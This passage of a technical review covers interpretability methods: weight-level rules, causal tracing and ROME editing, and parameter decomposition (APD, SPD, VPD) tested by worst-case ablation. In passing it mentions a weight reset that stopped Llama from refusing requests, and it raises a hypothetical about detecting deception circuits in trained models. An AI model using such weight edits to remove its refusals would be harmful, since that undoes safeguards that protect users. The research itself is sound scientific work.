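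Two scores then test each rule f. Let CE₀ be the cross-entropy of the intact model and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/ΔCE

CE_f is the cross-entropy when the weight is present only where the rule applies, and CE_¬f is the cross-entropy when it is present only where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose removing a weight raises cross-entropy from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies gives 2.002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, so inverse is 0.1. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. In effect, recovery and inverse test sufficiency and necessity for places in the text instead of parts of the model.

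The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The "robust" column includes only weights whose average score on ten further pieces of text is reliably high enough.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (from Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (from Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
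| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia suggests that most of its rules fitted only by luck, which can easily happen with 100 attempts per weight. The robust rates suggest that a single weight in an ordinary model almost never has a role that can be described this way. Most weights in sparse models don't either, although about a quarter of those with larger effects do.

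A rule of this kind predicts when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases. The test can still distinguish weights that matter in specific contexts from weights that matter in general. A super weight would probably fail the test, because removing one harms predictions almost everywhere and a rule is allowed to cover at most half of the text.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

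Researchers often support a claim about weights by editing those weights and checking that the behaviour changes. This evidence is weaker if editing other weights would have changed the behaviour in the same way. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested for this possibility with factual knowledge in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

They located facts with causal tracing. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs at one token, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns:

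tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised))

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.5, the effect is 0.54. A large effect suggests that these layers carry the fact.

To edit facts, they used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase, and edited 652 facts at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

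These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, which included erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the same noise that tracing uses. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL and for a second set of facts.

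Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, causal tracing would correctly show where the information is, but not the best place to change it. A successful edit is evidence about location only if the same edit works less well elsewhere, so it needs a control, as an ablation does.

Later findings are mixed. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiments, some of the most important positions in the model were among the worst to train, which fits the idea that importance is a poor guide to where to intervene. Selecting weights for a broad behaviour has worked better. Besides the reset that stopped Llama from refusing requests, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite Orgad and colleagues (2026), who found that harmful outputs depend on a compact set of weights that can be pruned. Bushnaq and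 colleagues also changed a small model by editing one rank-one part by hand. Shone and Dunlap's results on neurons suggest that single facts may be harder to locate because they are more spread out.

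## Splitting weight matrices into rank-one parts

Very few individual weights in an ordinary model have a role that anyone can describe, so parameter decomposition looks for combinations of weights instead. It writes a model's weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. For example, a part that stores the colour of the sky might make small contributions to many weights in several layers. Removing that part should change the model's answers about the sky and little else.

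There are endlessly many ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, so researchers need criteria for a good one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights. (This is a condition on weights, whereas the faithfulness gap of Wang and colleagues compares outputs.)
- Minimality: as few parts as possible reproduce the model's output on each input.
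- Simplicity: each part involves as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) dates from January 2025. It splits a network's weights into parts, each of which is a full set of weights for the network. For every batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then keeps the k parts with the highest estimates and runs the network on their sum. Training adjusts the parts so that this output matches the original network's and all the parts sum to the original weights. A penalty also pushes each part towards simpler matrices.

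Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network receives five numbers, most of them zero, squeezes them into two, and tries to recover all five:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The weight matrix W has two rows and five columns. If only the third input is nonzero, the output depends almost entirely on the third column. The right parts should therefore be five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts, so they can't find these five.

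APD found all five columns. Its versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns but were about 11% too small. In another toy network, 50 neurons compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, so the 100 functions have to share neurons. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also contained a little of a second function. This was more common in a version with the neurons spread over two layers.

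APD was unlikely to work on a real language model. Each part takes up as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and gradients often predict the effects of an ablation poorly.

### Random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addresses all three problems. It replaces APD's large parts with rank-one subcomponents, each stored as just two vectors. Small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, so researchers don't have to choose k. Training ablates the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and checks the output directly, instead of relying on gradient estimates.

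On the network with five inputs, SPD's subcomponents had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true columns and were within 1% of the right size. SPD also succeeded on a version with an extra 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle, while APD failed on it. SPD used two subcomponents for that matrix, the fewest that can add up to it.

The result for the 100 functions is harder to judge. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and the output matrix into 50 that were all important together, so they effectively form one block. APD had divided the same output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD got this wrong because k was badly chosen. They may be right, but they also write that they were originally unsure what the true mechanisms in this matrix were, so neither result can be checked against a known answer. SPD also gave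 roughly one subcomponent per function when the penalty on causal importance was too high. In their later work on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that this splitting mostly disappeared once they stopped the masks from falling below zero.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to transformers. They let the importance function look at other tokens, because a subcomponent's importance can depend on the surrounding text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" probably matters more for "manager" than the first. They tested this on a two-layer transformer that has to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six matrices it decomposed needed one subcomponent each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the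 copied token, needed 11.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes, and found 96 active subcomponents. With so little text, most subcomponents are not needed, and training can use them to build a new circuit that produces the right answers differently from the original model. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time during training.

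### How VPD works

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, is the version that produced the six subcomponents behind "her". It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u(c)·v(c)ᵀ + Δ, summed over all subcomponents c

where Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. The remainder always has a causal importance of zero, so the model should work without it.

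A separate transformer, the causal importance function, learns alongside the subcomponents. It reads the inputs to all 24 weight matrices at every token and gives each subcomponent its causal importance, g, at each token. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It can't write to the output directly, but its choice of which subcomponents to keep could carry information about the right answer. VPD limits this by allowing training to switch the discarded subcomponents back on, fully or partly. Each subcomponent's mask is

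m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. The masked matrix is the sum of all the subcomponents, each multiplied by its mask, plus the remainder multiplied by a mask of its own. If g is 1, the mask must be 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, it is 0.8. The output should stay almost the same for every choice of r.

Nobody can test every choice, so training combines five losses:

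| Loss | What it penalises | Property it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output when r is random | The output survives typical ablations of unimportant parts |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when an optimiser chooses r to increase it | The output survives harmful combinations too |
| Importance minimality | Σ gᵖ on each token | Few parts are important at once |
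| Frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ·log₂(1 + the part's total gᵖ over the batch) | Each part has one simple job |
| Remainder | The average squared entry of Δ | The parts add up to the weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A small p comes closer to counting the nonzero importances, but makes training harder at the start.

The adversarial and frequency losses are the main additions to SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial loss, an optimiser could make the masked model perform worse than random guessing by changing only supposedly unimportant parts.

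The frequency loss encourages splitting a subcomponent that has two unrelated jobs, for example one when v·x is positive and another when it is negative. Importance minimality doesn't encourage this, because the split doesn't reduce the number of important parts per token. If one subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 100 tokens, its frequency penalty is 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. Splitting it into two subcomponents that each have an importance of 1 on 50 tokens lowers the total to 2 × 50 × log₂(51), or about 567.

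### A worked example

Take a matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second alone, so it turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₂). Here is one way to write it as three rank-one subcomponents:

- A outputs (2x₁, 0).
- B outputs (0, x₁ + x₂).
- C outputs (0, −x₁).

On the input (3, 0), A gives (6, 0), B gives (0, 3) and C gives (0, −3). The total is (6, 0), which is correct. Suppose the causal importance function gives A an importance of 1 and both B and C an importance of 0. These are some of the permitted masks:

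| Mask on A | Mask on B | Mask on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (6, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (6, 0) |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | (6, 2.1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (6, 3) |

B and C cancel, so removing them together does no harm, and this decomposition would pass a test that only removed all the unimportant parts at once. Random masks reveal the problem, giving an average squared error of 1.5, and the worst choice of masks gives an error of 9. Training can lower the error by counting B and C as important, but it then incurs a penalty for three important parts. Merging B and C into one subcomponent, D, which outputs (0, x₂), works better. On this input D outputs zero whatever its mask, so only A is important.

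Backups behave differently from parts that cancel. When two subcomponents are interchangeable, the minimality losses favour giving only one of them an importance of 1, even though the other could replace it. Discussing self-repair in their work on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues similarly note that an output doesn't always depend on a causally important subcomponent. The important subcomponents are therefore better evidence of what is sufficient for an output than of what is necessary.

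### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of their model's 67 million weights. A subcomponent counts as in use if its average causal importance is above one millionth.

| Layer | Available | In use | Important on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
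| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On an average token, 205 subcomponents matter, which is 2.1% of those in use. Each contains at most 3,840 numbers, so together they contain fewer than 800,000, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

The method takes a lot of computation. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), training the causal importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

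Bushnaq and colleagues measured the decomposed model's cross-entropy on new text, leaving out the remainder Δ, to see how much of the original model's ability the subcomponents capture. They also report "pretraining compute recovered", which compares the decomposed model with the original at earlier stages of training. A value of 10% means the decomposed model predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training.

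| Masks | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The compute figures look much worse than the cross-entropies because language models improve very slowly late in training. A 0.01 increase in cross-entropy is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The 205-part explanation scores 11.8%, with a cross-entropy of 2.94, or a perplexity of about 19 instead of 15. The 26.9% score is for random masks, which leave the unimportant subcomponents half on, on average. The 205-part explanation therefore captures most of what the model predicts but misses much of what it learned in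 the last 88% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the scores in the last four rows by training on those masks directly. They chose not to, because the decomposition could then score well without capturing more of the model's real computation. The only comparable published figure they know of is 10%, for an SAE with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4. Decomposing every layer is harder, so 8–27% compares well, but the measure also depends on how long each model was trained.

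### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once and measuring the increase in cross-entropy. VPD increased it less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted active parts per matrix, per reconstructed MLP output, or by all the numbers in those parts.

However, they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations, which favours VPD on a test of the final output. They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too. Some received the original model's activations as inputs, some received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, and some replaced only one layer at a time. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy when the test matched the training and when it didn't.

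| Method | Matching test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders, inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the training objectives match. Transcoders with 16 active latents and original inputs raised cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD's remaining advantage is that it does about equally well on all three tests. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the transcoders learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each MLP does. The large increases in the transcoders' cross-entropy on different tests support this. But VPD's training already includes many kinds of partial replacement, so it would be fairer to test stability with transcoders trained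 on a random mix of all three settings.

VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of standard transcoders. To test this, the researchers gave a language model texts on which a subcomponent or latent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to identify the exception. VPD matched the standard transcoders only after the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, which hardly changed the cross-entropy.

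### Feature splitting and retraining

VPD should resist feature splitting because its random masks can switch unimportant subcomponents back on. Suppose training replaced one general subcomponent with many specialised copies, each important only in its own context. In any one context, the masks would leave many of the other copies partly on, and the copies' combined output would be too large or point in the wrong direction.

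This fits the stable count of 6,500–7,000 subcomponents in use, especially since sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. (That count includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, while the 9,972 uses a different definition.) Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for latents or subcomponents with more than one match in a larger decomposition. They counted two as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57.0% had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents had more than one match in a decomposition with eight times as many available.

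The constant count is better evidence than the 2.7%, because VPD's subcomponents often lack a close match even in a decomposition of the same size. When the researchers retrained VPD with a different random seed, the average best match between output directions was 0.48. With similarities that low, few subcomponents could have several matches above 0.5, even if VPD were splitting them.

This inconsistency is itself a concern. For complete rank-one matrices, which must match in both their input and output directions, the average best match was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but well below what it would be if the same parts had returned. Transcoders trained on the final output were no better than VPD, scoring 0.35–0.44 for their directions, while standard transcoders reached 0.61–0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.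 If so, claims about a particular subcomponent need more caution than claims about what the whole set can do, as with the latents of a single SAE.

### Grouping subcomponents into larger components

A mechanism may need several directions or several layers, so one subcomponent might be only a piece of it. In the toy models, the researchers knew which pieces belonged together. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens. They look for the grouping with the lowest cost:

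cost = Σ s(i)·(log₂ k + α·r(i)), summed over all groups i

Here k is the number of groups, s(i) is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group i is important, and r(i) is the number of subcomponents in group i. Identifying an important group takes log₂ k bits, and α·r(i) is the description length of the group's contents. Merging two subcomponents saves bits on tokens where both are important, but where only one is, the description includes the other unnecessarily.

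For two subcomponents that are important equally often, merging lowers the cost if

α < (q/(1 − q))·(log₂ k)/2

where q is the chance that one is important when the other is. With 10,000 groups, the limit is about 60 for q = 0.9 and 6.6 for q = 0.5. Setting α to 20 would therefore merge the first pair and leave the second apart.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly makes one of the merges that give the lowest values of the objective it minimizes, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. It continues until only one group remains, then returns to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

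Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. The method also compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose pieces work at different positions, such as an attention circuit that matches one word with an earlier one.

Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested grouping by joint importance on 20 decompositions of toy models. This recovered the known groups with an average score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best alternative, based on gradients and activations, scored 0.25. When Mayner rounded the importances to 0 or 1, the score for joint importance fell to 0.98 with a cut-off of 0.1 and to 0.76 with a cut-off of 0.01, the default in the VPD method. The drop varied a lot between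 types of model, but a higher cut-off seems worth trying.

Mayner also sorted the language model's subcomponents into 1,024 groups. For "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups that joint importance had linked to the prediction restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her" with everything else turned off. Groups based on the two main alternatives restored almost none. But ablating the joint-importance groups also did much more damage to unrelated text. These groups may therefore succeed partly because they include subcomponents that the model needs for all text, which would make them poor explanations of pronouns in particular.

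### Parts that are always in use

All three decomposition methods look for parts that the model needs only some of the time. One objection is that the most important circuits may be active on most tokens. For example, circuits for deception might rarely be active on ordinary text but be active much more often after further training, if the model had learned to deceive.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that VPD can find parts that are nearly always in use. In the second layer's attention, they found a pair of subcomponents that help the model attend to the previous token and other recent ones. One is causally important on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. The researchers concede that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. If two circuits are both common but not always in use together, separating them would lower the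 training loss, so VPD should in theory be able to do it, though the researchers don't know whether it would in practice.

SPD found 50 subcomponents in the output matrix for the 100 functions. Their sum was right, but their individual directions were arbitrary, because the losses don't favour any particular way of dividing a block that is used on every input. The choice of text could therefore matter. Two circuits that always work together in one collection of texts might be separable in another, where the model sometimes uses one without the other.

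## Testing rank-one parts by worst-case ablation and by editing

VPD has to account for the model's whole output at every position, so it marks hundreds of subcomponents as important even on a short prompt. To explain why the model predicted one particular word, Bushnaq and colleagues made shorter lists by running a second search on a single prompt. The length of each list depended heavily on how the search treated the subcomponents left off it.

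### Six subcomponents or 150

In "The princess lost her crown", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The second search leaves the subcomponents as they are and learns new importances g for this prediction alone. It minimises

−log P(her) + λ·Σ g^0.3

where P(her) is the probability of "her" with the masked weights, and λ sets how strongly to favour short lists. Only subcomponents that VPD already considered important on this prompt can stay on the list. At VPD's average of 205 per token, the three tokens up to "lost" would supply about 600 candidates, counting a subcomponent once for each token where it matters.

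Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search in two main ways. In the simpler version, the importances are the masks, so a subcomponent with an importance of zero is off. This version found the six subcomponents on the gender and verb paths. In the stricter version, as in VPD's training, a subcomponent omitted from the list can be off, on or anywhere in between. Half of the prediction loss comes from random settings of these subcomponents, and half from settings optimised to do as much damage as possible. This version kept 150 subcomponents.

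The table gives the probability of "her" for each list.

| Subcomponents kept | Importances used as masks | Rest partly on at random | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

In the first two columns, both lists do better than the intact model. That is a warning sign, because an explanation of the model should also reproduce its uncertainty. The list of six looks even better under random partial ablation, and only the worst case shows that something is missing. Searching with random settings but no optimiser didn't help much, since it gave a list of 14 that also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

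The difference between 6 and 150 is partly due to the length penalty, λ, which Bushnaq and colleagues set to 1.0 for the short list and 0.09 for the long one. A lighter penalty would probably have lengthened the short list, so the two sizes are hard to compare, but the six still fail the worst-case test.

### How the optimiser finds a damaging ablation

The optimiser works by projected gradient ascent:

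1. Give each subcomponent its mask from VPD's training, m = g + (1 − g)·r.
2. Run the prompt with these masks and calculate how −log P(her) would change with a small change in each r.
3. Move every r in the direction that makes "her" less likely. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearer end.
4. Repeat. For the princess prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues used four steps with a learning rate of 1.

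An example shows why worst-case ablation can succeed where random settings fail. Suppose that three subcomponents affect the logits of two candidate words. K adds 2 to "her", R adds 6 to "his", and S subtracts 6 from "his". With all three on, the logits are 2 and 0, and "her" has a probability of 0.88. Removing both R and S leaves that probability unchanged, so K looks like a complete explanation. Setting R and S at random gives "her" an average probability of about 0.74, which is still fairly reassuring.

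Now suppose the optimiser starts with the masks for R and S at 0.5. The gradient is 0.72 for R's mask and −0.72 for S's. One step at a learning rate of 1 would take the masks to 1.22 and −0.22, which the optimiser clips to 1 and 0. "His" now has a logit of 6, and the probability of "her" falls to 0.02.

Adding S to the list solves the problem. The lowest probability the optimiser can then reach is the original 0.88, with R fully on. With R off, the probability rises to 0.9997 because S suppresses a rival that nothing promotes. Something similar may explain why the list of 150 gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when the rest of the model is off.

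Bushnaq and colleagues think the six subcomponents fail because they make "her" likely but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words. When everything else is off, those parts are off too, so not suppressing them does no harm. Random settings leave most of the other subcomponents about half on, which probably keeps promotion and suppression roughly in balance.

This account is plausible, but the researchers didn't try to understand the whole list of 150. They argue that all 150 probably play some role because the search would otherwise have dropped them. That shows only that they help against this optimiser. The search also trained the long list against the same kind of four-step attack later used to test it, so a stronger attack might well make it fail. Even against the four-step attack, the list reaches only 0.443, so it leaves something out too.

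However, the six parts do belong in the explanation. Removing just one of them, in the last layer's attention, from the otherwise intact model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

The same search on "The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The intact model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. With a list of 160 subcomponents, the probability is still 0.383 in the worst case, and 95 of the 160 also appear at the same positions in the princess list. Six subcomponents are again enough to predict "his" when everything else is off. With only these six on, the model also predicts "his" for the princess prompt, which suggests that it treats "his" as the default unless a female signal overrides it. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this short list unfaithful, but the ablation in the intact model also supports this idea and doesn't depend on any list, so the idea seems reasonable.

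### Closing a bracket

The other main example is the string "< u , v >", where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". The strict search kept 158 subcomponents and the simple search kept 14. The values of λ were much closer here, at 0.05 and 0.1, so the penalty probably explains less of the difference. The 14 subcomponents predict the bracket when all the others are turned off, but fail completely under worst-case ablation.

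Two subcomponents, in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers, contribute most directly to the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the intact model:

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 |
| One | 0.158 |
| The other | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The separate losses in probability, 0.389 and 0.304, add up to more than the original probability, so probabilities are a poor scale for judging whether the two effects overlap. Log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), work better. On this scale the separate falls are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19, almost exactly the joint fall of 3.22, so neither subcomponent seems to be a backup for the other. After the removal, the model shifts towards other delimiters such as ")". It still predicts a closing delimiter, but no longer specifically an angle bracket.

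The bracket case also provides the best evidence that worst-case ablation reflects what the model relies on. Removing the listed second-layer attention outputs at "v" from the intact model lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on them. If researchers keep only the 158 subcomponents and turn everything else off, removing the same outputs leaves the probability at about 1.000. If an optimiser sets the other subcomponents instead, the removal lowers the probability to 0.021. The keep-only test would have led a researcher to drop a part that the model needs, while the worst-case test agrees with the ablation of the intact model.

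A part can be necessary without explaining the behaviour. In the last layer's attention, removing all but one of the listed outputs lowers the probability only to 0.498, but removing the remaining one essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this output sets the typical size of the activations, which would make it similar to a super weight. A worst-case search will tend to keep such parts.

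The explanation also led to a correct prediction. Most of the attention subcomponents involved didn't seem to depend on the comma, so the researchers tested whether the model would close the bracket straight after "u". Its top choice there was ">", with a probability of 0.119.

### Do other masked subnetworks have the same problem?

Many methods look for the part of a network behind a behaviour by keeping some components and ablating the rest in one fixed way. Arora and colleagues, for instance, test their neuron circuits by setting every neuron outside the circuit to its mean. They also check that removing the circuit does about as much damage as removing everything. The six subcomponents behind "her" would do very well on the first test and probably quite well on the second, since removing just one of them changes the answer.

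Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the problem probably affects much subnetwork research. In the paper, they call it "very unlikely" that the masks learned by certain earlier methods would survive worst-case ablation. When they announced the work, they wrote more cautiously that it casts "some doubt" on subnetworks found by most other methods.

The cautious version is easier to defend because their examples are a few predictions by one small model, and all the parts are VPD subcomponents. None of the subnetworks they attacked came from another team. A search on one prompt can also adjust hundreds of importances to get only one word right, so accidental cancellations should be easy to find. The earlier mask methods they criticise learn one mask for a whole set of prompts. A cancellation would have to work on all of them, which is harder, although it could still happen if the prompts share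 a template.

There is independent evidence of the general problem. Drori's experiments with the nonsense task and the wrong pronoun rule, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used different models and ordinary neurons, and the masks did cover many prompts. Drori also cites earlier work in which masks made networks with random weights do well on vision tasks, although those networks had no learned mechanism to find.

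Drori also ranked a model's nodes by how much damage removing each one does, then checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had no recognisable meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep activations within their normal range. The attention output that the bracket prediction needs raises the same difficulty. An explanation that leaves out such a part is incomplete, but perhaps not in a way that matters to a reader.

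A developer of parameter decomposition replied to Drori that recent work on neurons might have the problem too, but the developer had not checked. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than learned masks because researchers don't prune them by directly minimising the loss on the task. This prediction is also untested.

Gao and colleagues, whose pruning method Drori examined, had already called their circuits "by no means maximally faithful". They tried one of the two conditions of a stricter test called causal scrubbing, and in early results that condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing replaces a value with any other value that should be equivalent according to the explanation. For example, if a neuron is supposed to exceed a threshold exactly when a variable contains a string, swapping in any other normal value above the threshold should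 make no difference.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that published circuits also differ in how badly they fail. They tested three circuits by resample ablation on a million pairs of prompts, with one prompt as the input and the other supplying the replacement values. One is the IOI circuit, another completes the description of a Python function, and the third completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model.

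| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python descriptions | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Published circuits vary in reliability. For the later-year circuit, the top prediction matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The IOI circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts outside the circuit become active there. The high averages are partly due to a harsh ablation, in which the replacement prompts could differ in object and place as well as in names.

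Comparing a subnetwork with random groups of the same size can show that it is special, but not that it is complete. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. The six subcomponents would almost certainly beat random groups of six as well.

### How much robustness to demand

A problem with the worst-case test is that its result depends on how thoroughly the optimiser searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this dependence for the whole decomposition, using 128 texts of 512 tokens and changing only subcomponents that VPD classified as unimportant.

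| Optimiser steps | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so with 160 steps the optimiser makes the model far worse than random guessing. The damage also shows no sign of levelling off, which means that no row in the table gives the true worst case.

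Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but they don't think it should have to survive every possible ablation, because some ablations make noise add up. Suppose a model has 10,000 idle subcomponents, and each pushes some logit up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they typically shift it by about 1, because most of the pushes cancel. If an optimiser removes only the negative ones, the rest shift it by about 50. A decomposition that most people would accept then fails the test, even though no idle subcomponent was doing anything useful.

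For this reason, when they evaluate the whole decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same r for a subcomponent in every text of the batch. A random push that is positive in one text may be negative in another, so the optimiser gains little from it and has to find systematic faults.

That restriction isn't available for a single prompt, so the optimiser controls only the subcomponents that VPD rated as important on that prompt, and all the others get random masks. This removes most of the idle parts, but it relies on the causal importance function being right. If the function wrongly gave a subcomponent an importance of zero, the optimiser can't use that subcomponent to expose the mistake. The optimiser could also exploit noise in a few hundred active subcomponents, so a failure on one prompt isn't conclusive by itself. In the bracket case, it is reassuring that the result agrees with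 ablations of the intact model.

The test may also be too strict because it treats rank-one subcomponents separately. If two of them belong to one mechanism, the optimiser can turn on one without the other, which nobody would want to do in practice.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, limit the adversary in a different way. They call a circuit "patching-robust" if, for every reference input x and every input z in a chosen continuous range,

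‖f_C(x | a(z)) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where f is the full model, f_C is the circuit, a(z) holds the values that the parts outside the circuit take when the model processes z, and δ is the allowed error. The adversary therefore chooses an input instead of setting each part separately, and can't create combinations of values that no input in the range would produce.

For small vision models, Hadad and colleagues have also replaced the search with a proof. A verification program receives a combined network in which one copy of the model processes z and passes the values of the excluded parts to the circuit processing x. The program then tries to prove that the error never exceeds δ. A proof rules out damaging ablations across the whole range, whereas an optimiser might miss one. Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes could break circuits chosen by testing samples. Such proofs are much harder for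 large networks, so researchers will probably have to rely on optimisers for language models for now.

Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest starting from the ablations someone might want to perform. For example, a person who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove subcomponents that matter for biology, and the model should still behave normally on other topics. It doesn't matter much if an unusual combination of 5,000 half-removed subcomponents would break the model. Another realistic requirement is that switching on the subcomponents needed for one prompt shouldn't spoil the explanation of another.

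This seems sensible, but it leaves a lot of room for choosing a convenient strength after seeing the results. A researcher can reduce the risk in a few ways:

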